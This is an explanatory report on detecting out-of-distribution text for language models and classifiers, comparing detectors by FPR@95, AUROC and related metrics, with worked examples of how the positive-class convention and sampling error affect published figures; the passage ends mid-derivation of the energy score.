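# Out-of-distribution detection for text models, and comparing detectors by FPR@95

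## What makes a text out-of-distribution, and what does a detector do about it?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Suppose a company trains a language model to summarise news articles, and a user pastes in a cooking recipe. The model has no built-in way to decline, so it writes a summary anyway, which may read smoothly. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and a less obvious one from earlier work. In that work, a summariser trained on BBC articles often failed on CNN articles by returning the sentence "All images are copyrighted". A detector runs alongside the model and tries to catch such texts, so that the system can tell the user it has no answer or hand the text to a person.

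A text is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. "Distribution" here means the process that produces the texts, which makes some of them likely and others next to impossible. Write $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ for the probability of a text $x$ under that process. Hofmann and colleagues call $x$ OOD when

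$$p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \epsilon$$

for some small cut-off $\epsilon$. Nobody can apply this rule as it stands, because nobody knows $p_{\text{ID}}$. The developer has a finite pile of news articles, and almost everything the newsroom will publish next year is missing from it.

One can train a language model to estimate the probability of a text, but the estimate depends heavily on the text's length. The probability is a product with one factor per word, so it shrinks as the text grows. If every word had a probability of one in ten, a 19-word film review would have a probability of $10^{-19}$ and a 230-word review $10^{-230}$, so no single threshold $\epsilon$ would suit both. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that raw sentence probability was highly sensitive to length when used as a detector. Averaging over the words removes this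 problem but leaves others. For example, their language model assigned a higher probability to a test input containing the phrase "and true is true" five times than to ordinary ID text.

Detectors therefore replace the true density with an OOD score, a number that rises as the input becomes more unusual. Ideally the score ranks texts as the true density would, with the rarest at the top, but it doesn't otherwise need to behave like a probability. Many papers flip the sign, so that a high score means an ordinary text. The detector flags any text that scores above a threshold, which is usually set using only ID data. If the ID data are news articles, for example, the threshold can be set so that 950 out of 1,000 articles the model has not trained on score below it. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of ID articles. FPR@95, in its most common form, is the share of OOD texts that score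 below the same threshold and are missed.

How much each error matters depends on the service. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) worry most about accepting an unsupported request, because the user then gets a completely wrong response, whereas a false alarm only leads to a fallback message and another try. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study filters placed in front of commercial language-model services and put more weight on valid requests that the filter rejects.

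### From text to score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer using the surrounding tokens. Many detectors need a single vector for the whole text, which they get by pooling the token vectors. The simplest kind of pooling takes the mean of the $S$ token vectors, $\bar{z} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} z_s$. Another common kind keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses this method.

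Training usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text by predicting missing or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as 15,000 customer requests labelled by what the customer wants. The vectors the model produces before fine-tuning are its pretrained features, and those it produces afterwards are its fine-tuned features. Detectors can use either, and the choice affects which kinds of unfamiliar text they catch. Much of the research on text uses RoBERTa, a 2019 model whose base version has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

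A fine-tuned classifier ends in a layer that outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities always add up to one over the classes the model was trained on, so a banking classifier that receives a question about the weather must divide all the probability among balance enquiries, transfers and lost cards. It may spread the probability fairly evenly, which is a useful sign that the question is out-of-distribution, but it may also put 0.95 on one class.

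*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) describes a document-processing platform in which a language model turns each document into an embedding and a final layer turns the embedding into a label. A detector uses either the embedding or the label to estimate how far the result can be trusted, and documents that fail this check go to a human reviewer.

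### Kinds of shift

A recipe differs from a news story in subject, layout and vocabulary all at once. To study detectors, researchers try to pull such differences apart. Arora and colleagues assume that one can split the representation of a text, $\phi(x)$, into two independent parts:

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)]$$

Semantic features $\phi_s$ vary with the label the classifier has to predict, while background features $\phi_b$ are independent of it, so $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$ for every label $y$. In film reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features for a classifier of positive and negative opinion, and "movie" is background. Book reviews still use "best" and "beautifully", but have a different word in place of "movie". Arora and colleagues admit that the split is a simplification, and in real text the two kinds of features often change together, but the field still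 takes its main vocabulary from it.

Semantic shift means that the input belongs to a class or topic absent from training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a system that books flights. The standard test dataset is CLINC150, by Larson and colleagues, which holds 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking and cooking. Researchers train on some of the intents and treat the rest as OOD. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) reports experiments with 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the intents. CLINC150 also contains 1,200 requests that match none of the 150 intents ("how are my sports teams doing"), so papers that use the dataset may count these requests, the held-out intents or both as OOD. Larson and colleagues collected the extra requests because they doubted that held-out classes were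 a good test, since a few coherent classes that differ a good deal from the training data are easier to detect than the varied requests of people who only partly know what a system can do. Collecting them was slow because only about 69 per cent of the requests that crowd workers wrote to be out of scope actually were.

With background shift, also called non-semantic shift, the classes stay the same while style, source, length or genre changes. The usual pair is SST-2 against IMDB. Both consist of film reviews with a positive or negative label, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, give average lengths of 19 tokens for SST-2 and 230 for IMDB. (Dataset names are slippery. The SST-2 that Baran and colleagues use is several times larger and averages under ten words.)

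In a cross-task pair, the two datasets come from different tasks, and both kinds of shift occur together. For example, a classifier that sorts online discussion posts by topic, using the old 20 Newsgroups collection, may be tested with SST-2 film reviews as the OOD data. Chen and colleagues treat each of these datasets as OOD for the other and call the pair cross-task. Uppaal and colleagues class the same pair as "semantic shift", so matching the two papers' results by heading alone would compare different things.

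| Kind of shift | ID data | OOD data | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | CLINC150, some intents | CLINC150, the other intents | the user's intent | style and length |
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | length and source | the two labels, the subject of film |
| Cross-task | 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | topic, genre, length, task | little beyond the language |

Arora and colleagues exclude cross-task pairs from their study because, they argue, users generally know what a model is for and seldom send it inputs meant for another task. That assumption is reasonable for a classifier inside a fixed pipeline but fits a chat window less well. Li and colleagues, for example, motivate their work with a shopping assistant that receives a request for medical advice.

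Two further pairs of terms overlap with these. In-domain OOD is an unseen class from the same domain as the training data, and out-of-domain OOD comes from another domain. Held-out intents are in-domain, while 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 is out-of-domain. Uppaal and colleagues also count SST-2 against IMDB as out-of-domain, because they treat separate datasets as separate domains. The other pair is near-OOD and far-OOD. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, define near-OOD as text in a similar style with a different meaning, and far-OOD as text that differs in both. Baran and colleagues use a looser, intuitive sense of similarity. With news headlines as ID, they count headlines from unseen categories and tweets on similar topics as near, reviews of films, hotels and restaurants as far, and text in foreign languages as a third group, "distinct".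 The tweets would be hard to place under Shaheen and Mendelson's definition, because they have similar topics to the headlines but different kinds of sentences.

The labels matter because detection difficulty follows them quite closely. The best detector in the comparison by Baran and colleagues measures the distance from a text to its nearest neighbours in the training set. Its AUROC was 80.1 per cent on the unseen headline categories, 92.9 on the tweets and 99.8 on IMDB reviews. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

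Research on images makes a similar distinction between semantic shift and covariate shift, which roughly corresponds to background shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. A vision system needs a semantic detector when a bicycle appears and it has no bicycle category, and a covariate detector when it has to work at night among familiar objects. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, survey related problems, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, and note that many of these tasks focus on semantic shift. The reason also applies to text. If the right class is missing from the label set, every prediction is wrong and the model should make none, whereas a right answer is still available after a background shift.

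### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

Detecting OOD text is therefore a different task from detecting a classifier's mistakes. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and measured 93.8 per cent accuracy on SST-2 itself. Accuracy was 92.0 per cent on IMDB, which is OOD by any of the definitions above, and 94.4 per cent on Yelp business reviews. An OOD detector that flags every IMDB review is working correctly, yet the classifier labels more than nine in ten of those reviews correctly. An ideal OOD detector would also miss all of the classifier's errors on SST-2, about 6 per cent of the examples, because those texts are in-distribution.

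The same experiment may understate the value of detectors based on the classifier's confidence. In separating SST-2 from IMDB, the confidence score reached an AUROC of only 66.2 per cent, compared with 97.9 per cent for a score from a language model. But a classifier that is mostly right on IMDB should be confident there, so its high confidence was a sound predictor of whether it would make an error, even though it was a poor sign of where the text came from.

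Researchers disagree about whether a system should reject text with a pure background shift. Arora and colleagues suggest that where models generalise well to such text, effort might go into adapting them to the new domain instead. Chen and colleagues answer that accuracy tends to fall significantly under such shifts, and that a cautious system should reject the text in safety-critical uses. The results support both positions, depending on the pair of datasets. A model trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, lost 22.6 points of accuracy on RTE, which tests much the same task with text from another source. When the model was trained on RTE and tested on SNLI, accuracy rose by 6.9 points.

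A third property, robustness, is how well the model performs on shifted text, whether or not anything flags it. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured robustness and detection separately in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They found that pretraining improved generalisation to OOD text and that pretrained models also detected such text surprisingly well. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes abrupt drops in performance, even in large models, when the input moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon. It lists retraining, prompting and retrieval among the remedies, none of which requires a detector.

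A model can also detect that a text is unusual and still handle it less accurately. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With errors in 5 per cent of the words, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors.

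### Models that have read much of the web

So far we have assumed that we can say what the training distribution is. That is easy for a classifier trained from scratch on film reviews. A large language model, however, has trained on a broad sample of the web, which surely contains millions of recipes, film reviews, medical questions and typing errors. Shaheen and Mendelson say the boundary between ID and OOD has become blurry for such models, and Suresh and colleagues say true OOD datasets are challenging to define.

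One response is to use a small model whose training data is known. Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories with almost no typing errors, and then added errors to new stories at a controlled rate. They tracked the effect with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal vectors into separate features. When every word contained an error, nearly 30 per cent more features became active than on clean text. These stories were out-of-distribution in the strict sense, because the model had seen almost no typing errors in training. The MMLU result above shows that the larger models are fragile, but it doesn't establish whether the misspelt questions were unlike their training data, since typing errors are common on the web.

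The more common response is to declare what counts as ID. Uppaal and colleagues, in a footnote, define ID by the downstream dataset, regardless of what the model saw in pretraining. If 20 Newsgroups is the declared set, film reviews are OOD even for a model pretrained on thousands of them. Recent work on deployed systems declares a scope instead of a dataset. Shaheen and Mendelson ask whether a request $x$ falls inside an agent's scope $S$, using example requests as a proxy for the distribution. Li and colleagues do the same for a service and build their test pairs accordingly. One pairs the travel intents of CLINC150 with its banking intents, and another pairs 38 intents from Banking77, a set of customer queries to a bank, with the other 39.

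Declaring the boundary makes the problem well-posed, but the detector then measures how far a text departs from a chosen set of examples, rather than how unfamiliar the text is to the model. The model may be able to handle a request that its operator has ruled out. A request can also be in scope but statistically OOD. In one test, Li and colleagues had another language model reword 500 requests from within the Banking77 scope without changing what the customer wants. These are still valid requests by the operator's definition, but they may well be OOD by the statistical definition because the wording comes from a different source. A detector that flags them correctly identifies a background shift, but it also rejects requests that should have been served.

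## What does FPR@95 measure, and how is it calculated?

Once a developer has declared what counts as ID, testing a detector takes two sets of texts: ID texts that the model has not trained on, and OOD texts. FPR@95, short for "false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate", reduces the scores on both sets to one number. The common form introduced earlier takes four steps to calculate:

1. Give every text in both sets an OOD score.
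2. Sort the ID scores and choose the threshold $t$ that 95 per cent of them fall below.
3. Count the OOD texts that also score below $t$. The detector wrongly accepts these.
4. Divide that count by the number of OOD texts.

With 1,000 ID texts and 1,000 OOD texts, the threshold lies between the 950th and 951st lowest ID scores. If 430 OOD texts score below it, FPR@95 is 43 per cent. A perfect detector gets 0. A detector that scores texts at random gets 95 per cent, because it accepts OOD texts as often as ID texts.

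The name comes from binary classification and makes sense here only if ID is the "positive" class. The 950 accepted ID texts are then true positives (TP) and the 50 flagged ones false negatives (FN), while the 430 accepted OOD texts are false positives (FP) and the 570 flagged ones true negatives (TN). *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) writes the metric in terms of these counts:

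$$\text{FPR}(t) = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} = \frac{430}{430 + 570} = 0.43$$

Each threshold gives a pair of rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the share of OOD texts accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of ID texts accepted on the vertical. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, while FPR@95 is the horizontal position at which the curve reaches a height of 0.95.

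### Where the metric came from

FPR@95 became familiar through research on images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, a detector that rescales a classifier's softmax and slightly alters the input image to separate ID from OOD scores. They tested it on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using crops from another photograph collection as the OOD data. ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent, while AUROC rose from 95.3 to 99.1 per cent, which looks like a much smaller gain. They also tuned ODIN with FPR@95, choosing the settings that gave the lowest value on 1,000 images set aside from each OOD dataset.

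Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a general version, FPR*N*, which is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is *N* per cent. They cite papers from 2016 for it, so the metric is older than ODIN. Their method trains a classifier to be unsure about a large, varied collection of outliers, hoping it will then be unsure about other unfamiliar inputs. They reported FPR95 on images but FPR90 on text. For a classifier of 20 Newsgroups posts, their method reduced FPR90 from 42.4 to 4.9 per cent. Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig (2021), in *PnPOOD*, also use FPR@90 for text. FPR@90 figures aren't comparable with FPR@95 figures, because catching the last few per cent of the positive class usually adds the most false positives.

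### Two conventions for the positive class

A larger obstacle to comparing papers is that researchers define the positive class differently. Liang and colleagues call ID inputs positive, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so the same name refers to two different metrics.

| Convention | The threshold | FPR@95 is the share of |
|---|---|---|
| ID-positive | accepts 95% of ID inputs | OOD inputs wrongly accepted |
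| OOD-positive | flags 95% of OOD inputs | ID inputs wrongly flagged |

Suppose a detector's ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its OOD scores one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Under the ID-positive convention the threshold is 1.645, the point that 95 per cent of ID scores fall below, and the share of OOD scores below it is

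$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.645 - 2}{2}\right) = \Phi(-0.18) \approx 0.43$$

Under the OOD-positive convention the threshold has to drop until 95 per cent of OOD scores lie above it, which happens at $2 - 1.645 \times 2 = -1.29$. The share of ID scores above that point is

$$1 - \Phi(-1.29) \approx 0.90$$

So the same detector, with the same scores, has an FPR@95 of 43 per cent or 90 per cent. The OOD scores are widely spread, and their lower tail extends far into the range of the ID scores, so to catch 95 per cent of the OOD inputs, the detector must also flag 90 per cent of the ID inputs.

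AUROC is the same whichever class is positive. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has mean 2 and variance $1 + 4 = 5$, so the OOD score is higher with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.81$ under either convention. Switching the positive class mirrors the ROC curve about a diagonal, which preserves the area under it but changes the point on the curve that gives FPR@95.

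If both distributions have the same standard deviation, the ROC curve is symmetric and the two conventions give the same FPR@95. For example, with means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, both give 36 per cent. If the means are instead 1.265 apart, both give 65 per cent, and the AUROC is 0.81, the same as the first detector's. This detector is worse than the first under the ID-positive convention (65 against 43 per cent) but better under the OOD-positive one (65 against 90 per cent).

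Among the main sources on text, Chen and colleagues treat ID as the positive class. They call the metric FAR95 and define it as the proportion of OOD samples judged to be ID. Hofmann and colleagues also treat ID as positive, setting the threshold so that it correctly accepts 95 per cent of ID samples. Rawat and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Both conventions remain in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs mistaken for ID, while *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which deals with graphs rather than text, counts ID inputs mistaken for OOD.

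OpenOOD, the main benchmark suite for images, changed which class it treats as positive between versions. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats ID samples as positive, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD samples as positive, citing general practice in machine learning. An FPR@95 from one version is therefore not comparable with one from the other, even on the same datasets. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, follows v1.5 in treating OOD samples as positive, but describes FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95 per cent of the ID data is correctly classified. If OOD is positive, the false positives are the misclassified ID samples, so that rate would be 5 per cent for every detector, and the description only works if ID is positive.

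Software libraries also differ in which class they treat as positive. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels OOD inputs 1, the positive class, while the evaluation code of another Python library, detectors, labels ID inputs 1 and computes the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 0.95. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) adds to the confusion by defining FPR@95 as the proportion of OOD samples mistaken for ID, then describing it as a model's tendency to raise false alarms. A false alarm is an ID input flagged as OOD, and under the survey's definition the false alarm rate is always 5 per cent. The most reliable guide to a paper's convention is the sentence that states which inputs are accepted or rejected. From here on, this report uses the ID-positive convention unless stated otherwise.

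### When AUROC and FPR@95 disagree

Papers usually report both metrics, and the best detector by one is not always the best by the other. Hofmann and colleagues compared detectors on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, using its training corpus as the ID data. The table shows two of the detectors. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and AP-OOD learns to weight the text's token vectors before measuring a distance.

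| OOD texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, AP-OOD | FPR@95, perplexity | FPR@95, AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Chan posts | 65.1 | **88.0** | **72.7** | 88.3 |
| Company annual reports | 48.3 | **68.1** | **86.9** | 91.5 |
| Long-COVID articles | 89.5 | **91.8** | 68.6 | **40.3** |
| Clinical records | 85.9 | **86.4** | 65.2 | **57.4** |
| Tweets | **99.2** | 99.1 | 2.9 | **1.5** |

(All values are percentages, and bold marks the better of the two detectors.)

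AUROC and FPR@95 rank AP-OOD and perplexity differently on three of the five datasets, although the gap on tweets is tiny. On 4Chan posts, AP-OOD has a much better AUROC than perplexity but a considerably worse FPR@95. On annual reports, perplexity's AUROC is slightly worse than chance, yet its FPR@95 is lower than AP-OOD's.

Reading AUROC as an average makes the 4Chan result easier to follow. If we give each OOD text a rank equal to the percentage of ID texts that score below it, AUROC is the mean of these ranks. FPR@95 is the percentage of ranks that are below 95, regardless of how far below they are.

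AP-OOD places about 12 per cent of the 4Chan posts above the threshold. Its mean rank is 88, so the posts it misses must have an average rank of about 87. They look more unusual than most ID text, but less unusual than the strangest 5 per cent of it. Perplexity places 27 per cent of the posts above the threshold, and the ones it misses have an average rank of about 53, near the middle of the ID text. On the ROC plot, AP-OOD's curve climbs steeply, then becomes almost flat before it reaches 0.95. Perplexity's curve stays closer to the diagonal but reaches 0.95 at a lower false positive rate. The curves must cross, because if one lay above the other everywhere, its detector would score better on both metrics.

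Which detector is better for 4Chan posts therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. If the operator flags 5 per cent of ID traffic, perplexity catches more than twice as many of the posts as AP-OOD, which catches 12 per cent. At 20 per cent of ID traffic, AP-OOD would catch at least 49 per cent, by the same arithmetic on ranks.

A detector that gave every OOD text a rank between 90 and 95 would have an AUROC above 90 per cent but an FPR@95 of 100 per cent. Liang and colleagues found something close to this on images when they tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, against random noise. The plain softmax detector had an AUROC of 84.3 per cent and an FPR@95 of 99.2 per cent, which is worse than the 95 per cent expected from random scoring.

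AUROC and FAR95 can disagree about whether a change improves a detector, even when both are averaged over several datasets. Chen and colleagues report averages over eight pairs of text datasets for a distance-based detector that uses fine-tuned features. Adding a training objective meant to pull texts of the same class together improved the detector's AUROC from 80.4 to 82.2 per cent but worsened its FAR95 from 57.4 to 60.4 per cent.

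### What the figure means when OOD texts are rare

AUROC and FPR@95 are both calculated within each class, so neither depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the workload of whoever reviews the flagged texts depends on it heavily. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1 per cent are OOD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 10 per cent, which would be a strong result on most of the datasets above. At the 95 per cent threshold, the detector flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 ID requests, giving 495 false alarms. It also flags 90 of the 100 OOD requests. The reviewer therefore sees 585 flagged requests, of which about 15 per cent are OOD.

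In general, if OOD inputs make up a share $\pi$ of the traffic and $F$ is the detector's FPR@95, the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05(1-\pi)}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD texts, the same detector's precision would be about 95 per cent. A researcher who looks only at a balanced benchmark can easily miss how different precision will be in deployment.

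Lowering FPR@95 hardly helps here. A detector with an FPR@95 of zero would catch all 100 OOD requests, but it would still raise 495 false alarms at this threshold, because the metric fixes the share of ID requests flagged at 5 per cent. Its precision would be only 17 per cent. A service with rare OOD inputs would do better to raise the threshold and accept more misses. With the normal distributions of the earlier example, a threshold that keeps 95 per cent of ID requests raises 495 false alarms and catches 57 OOD requests. One that keeps 99 per cent raises 99 false alarms and catches about 44, which triples the precision but misses about 13 more OOD requests.

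Under the OOD-positive convention, a detector with an FPR@95 of 10 per cent would catch 95 OOD inputs and raise 990 false alarms. Someone who misreads the convention could misjudge the review workload by a factor of two.

### How precise is one figure?

An FPR@95 estimate has sampling error from both the ID and the OOD texts. Suppose the detector with a true FPR@95 of 43 per cent is tested on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD texts. If the threshold were known exactly, the share of OOD texts accepted would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.43 \times 0.57 / 1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points.

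But the threshold is itself an estimate. The share of all ID texts that fall below it has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1000}$, about 0.7 points, so a threshold meant to accept 95 per cent may really accept anything from about 93.6 to 96.4 per cent. In score units the threshold is 1.645 with a standard error of 0.067. How much this matters depends on how densely the OOD scores crowd around the threshold. In this example each point of error in the ID share moves FPR@95 by 1.9 points, which adds a standard error of 1.3 points. The two sources of error combine as

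$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{OOD}}} + r^2\,\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n_{\text{ID}}}}$$

where $r$ is that exchange rate of 1.9. The total is 2.0 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 47 per cent. AUROC on the same texts has a standard error of about 1 point. With only 100 OOD texts, the standard error of FPR@95 rises to about 5 points, and many differences between published detectors are smaller than that.

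Published standard deviations show the same pattern. Hofmann and colleagues repeated their experiments over five data splits and training runs. For a summariser trained on BBC articles, with CNN and Daily Mail articles as OOD, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for AP-OOD's AUROC and 1.7 points for its FPR@95. In an English-to-French translation task with film subtitles as OOD, a version of AP-OOD that scores the model's output had standard deviations of 1.4 points for AUROC and 7.1 points for FPR@95. These figures also include variation between training runs, which the formula leaves out.

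A two-point gain on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better if the detectors were tested on separate samples. When both score the same texts, part of the sampling error cancels, and a paired significance test can use this.

### Criticism and alternatives

The most common complaint about FPR@95 is that there is no particular reason to choose 95 per cent. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on monitoring arc welding, calls the metric practical but notes that it relies on "one arbitrary threshold". The 4Chan result shows that a detector can look poor at that threshold and much better at a slightly different one.

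AUROC avoids the choice of a single threshold, and according to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) it is the standard metric on OpenOOD's online leaderboard. But the area includes thresholds at which a service would flag half its ordinary traffic, and a gain there counts as much as a gain at a threshold someone might actually use. The forum post *PSA*, about classifiers in AI alignment research, warns that AUROC has shortcomings. Among the alternatives people propose, it mentions precision-recall curves and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the counts of true and false positives and negatives at one threshold.

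AUPR is the area under a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of the positive class that the detector finds. Hendrycks and colleagues favour it when OOD inputs are infrequent, because it takes their base rate into account. Their tests had one OOD example for every five ID examples, so a detector that scored at random would get an AUPR of about 17 per cent. Their softmax baseline for SST film reviews got 22.9 per cent, only slightly above that. The drawback is that the same detector gets a different AUPR on a benchmark with a different ratio of OOD to ID examples. AUPR also depends on which class is positive. Papers write AUPR-In when ID is positive and AUPR-Out when OOD is, and for the noise images above Liang and colleagues report 90.2 and 70.9 per cent respectively. *OpenMIBOOD* combines the two into a harmonic mean.

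The best detector can depend on the metric. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) ran ODIN on several image classifiers, with a range of settings for each. The best AUROC, the best AUPR and the lowest FPR@95 each came from a different classifier.

Another option is to report the false positive rate at a different true positive rate, as papers that use FPR@90 do. A service that rarely receives OOD inputs might prefer FPR@99, the share of OOD inputs it misses when it accepts 99 per cent of ID inputs. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which works on images, also reports the rate of correct classification at a chosen false positive rate, so that the classifier's mistakes count too. Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", but it adds no information because it is half the false positive rate plus 2.5 percentage points.

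Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a more radical change in 2023. Their area under the threshold curve, AUTC, rewards a detector for keeping the two sets of scores far apart, which ought to make a threshold easier to choose. In the pytorch-ood code, AUTC is the average of two areas, one under the false positive rate and one under the false negative rate, with the threshold on the horizontal axis. For scores that run from 0 to 1, with OOD as the positive class, this simplifies to

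$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}} - \bar{s}_{\text{ID}})\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean score of each set. Lower is better. The metric therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Squaring every score would leave each text's rank, and with it AUROC and FPR@95, exactly as before, but it would change AUTC. That makes comparisons awkward between detectors whose scores have different units, such as a probability and a distance.

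There is a good case for keeping FPR@95 alongside these. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a strict threshold allows clear comparisons among strong detectors. The ODIN result supports this, since the remaining errors are hard to see in an AUROC already above 95 per cent. *STOOD-X methodology* makes a similar case for settings where the detector must recognise nearly all of the positive class. The ID-positive version also has a practical advantage because its threshold can be set with ID texts alone, whereas the OOD-positive version requires a representative sample of the OOD texts that users will send, which a developer seldom has before launch.

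## How can a text classifier's outputs and embeddings reveal unfamiliar text?

A post-hoc detector calculates an OOD score from a trained text classifier's embedding $h$ of each text, or from the logits $f = W^\top h + b$ that the last layer computes from $h$. It doesn't change the classifier, so a developer can add it to a system that is already running. Most post-hoc detectors come from research on images, and Hofmann and colleagues warn that applying them to text isn't straightforward, especially when the model generates text. The same formulas work for a classifier that pools each text into one vector, but the results from images often don't hold for text.

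### Scores from the logits

The oldest score is one minus the highest softmax probability, $1 - \max_i p_i$. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and *SABRE* (2026) describes it as still the most cited. The developer stores nothing extra except a threshold. The score relies on the fact that a classifier's highest probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even if it is too high for both. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its highest probability averaged 91 per cent. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90 per cent, because most real digits got an even higher probability.

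Early results from using a classifier's highest softmax probability to detect unfamiliar text were uneven. With a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, this score separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95 per cent, but with a classifier trained on 15 of the 20 Newsgroups topics, the AUROC was only 75 per cent on the other five. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the AUROC was 61 per cent, and the highest probability on weblog words averaged 93 per cent. The score fails when an unfamiliar text contains strong cues for a known class. For example, a classifier of film reviews gives a hotel review full of praise a high probability of being positive, because the score does not measure whether the review is about a film.

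Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes this from ODIN, which also makes a small change to the input. A word can't change by a small amount, so for text the change would have to be made to the embeddings. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve detection, because the highest probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same $T$ doesn't change how the texts are ranked.

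With more classes, raising $T$ can change the order. Logits of (3, 0, 0) give a highest probability of 0.91 at $T = 1$, and logits of (3, 1, −10) give 0.88. At $T = 10$ the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.48, so the second text looks more familiar. As $T$ grows, the ranking depends increasingly on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. The developer has to store only $T$, but it is hard to choose. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) object that ODIN's settings were tuned on OOD samples, which a developer often can't obtain in advance.

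The energy score uses information that softmax throws away. Logits of (10, 6) and (2, −2) both give a highest probability of 0.98, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The energy score is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i/T}$$

and usually $T = 1$. It gives −10.0 for the first pair of logits and −2.0 for the second, so the second text counts as more unusual. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that at $T = 1$

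$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i f_i$$

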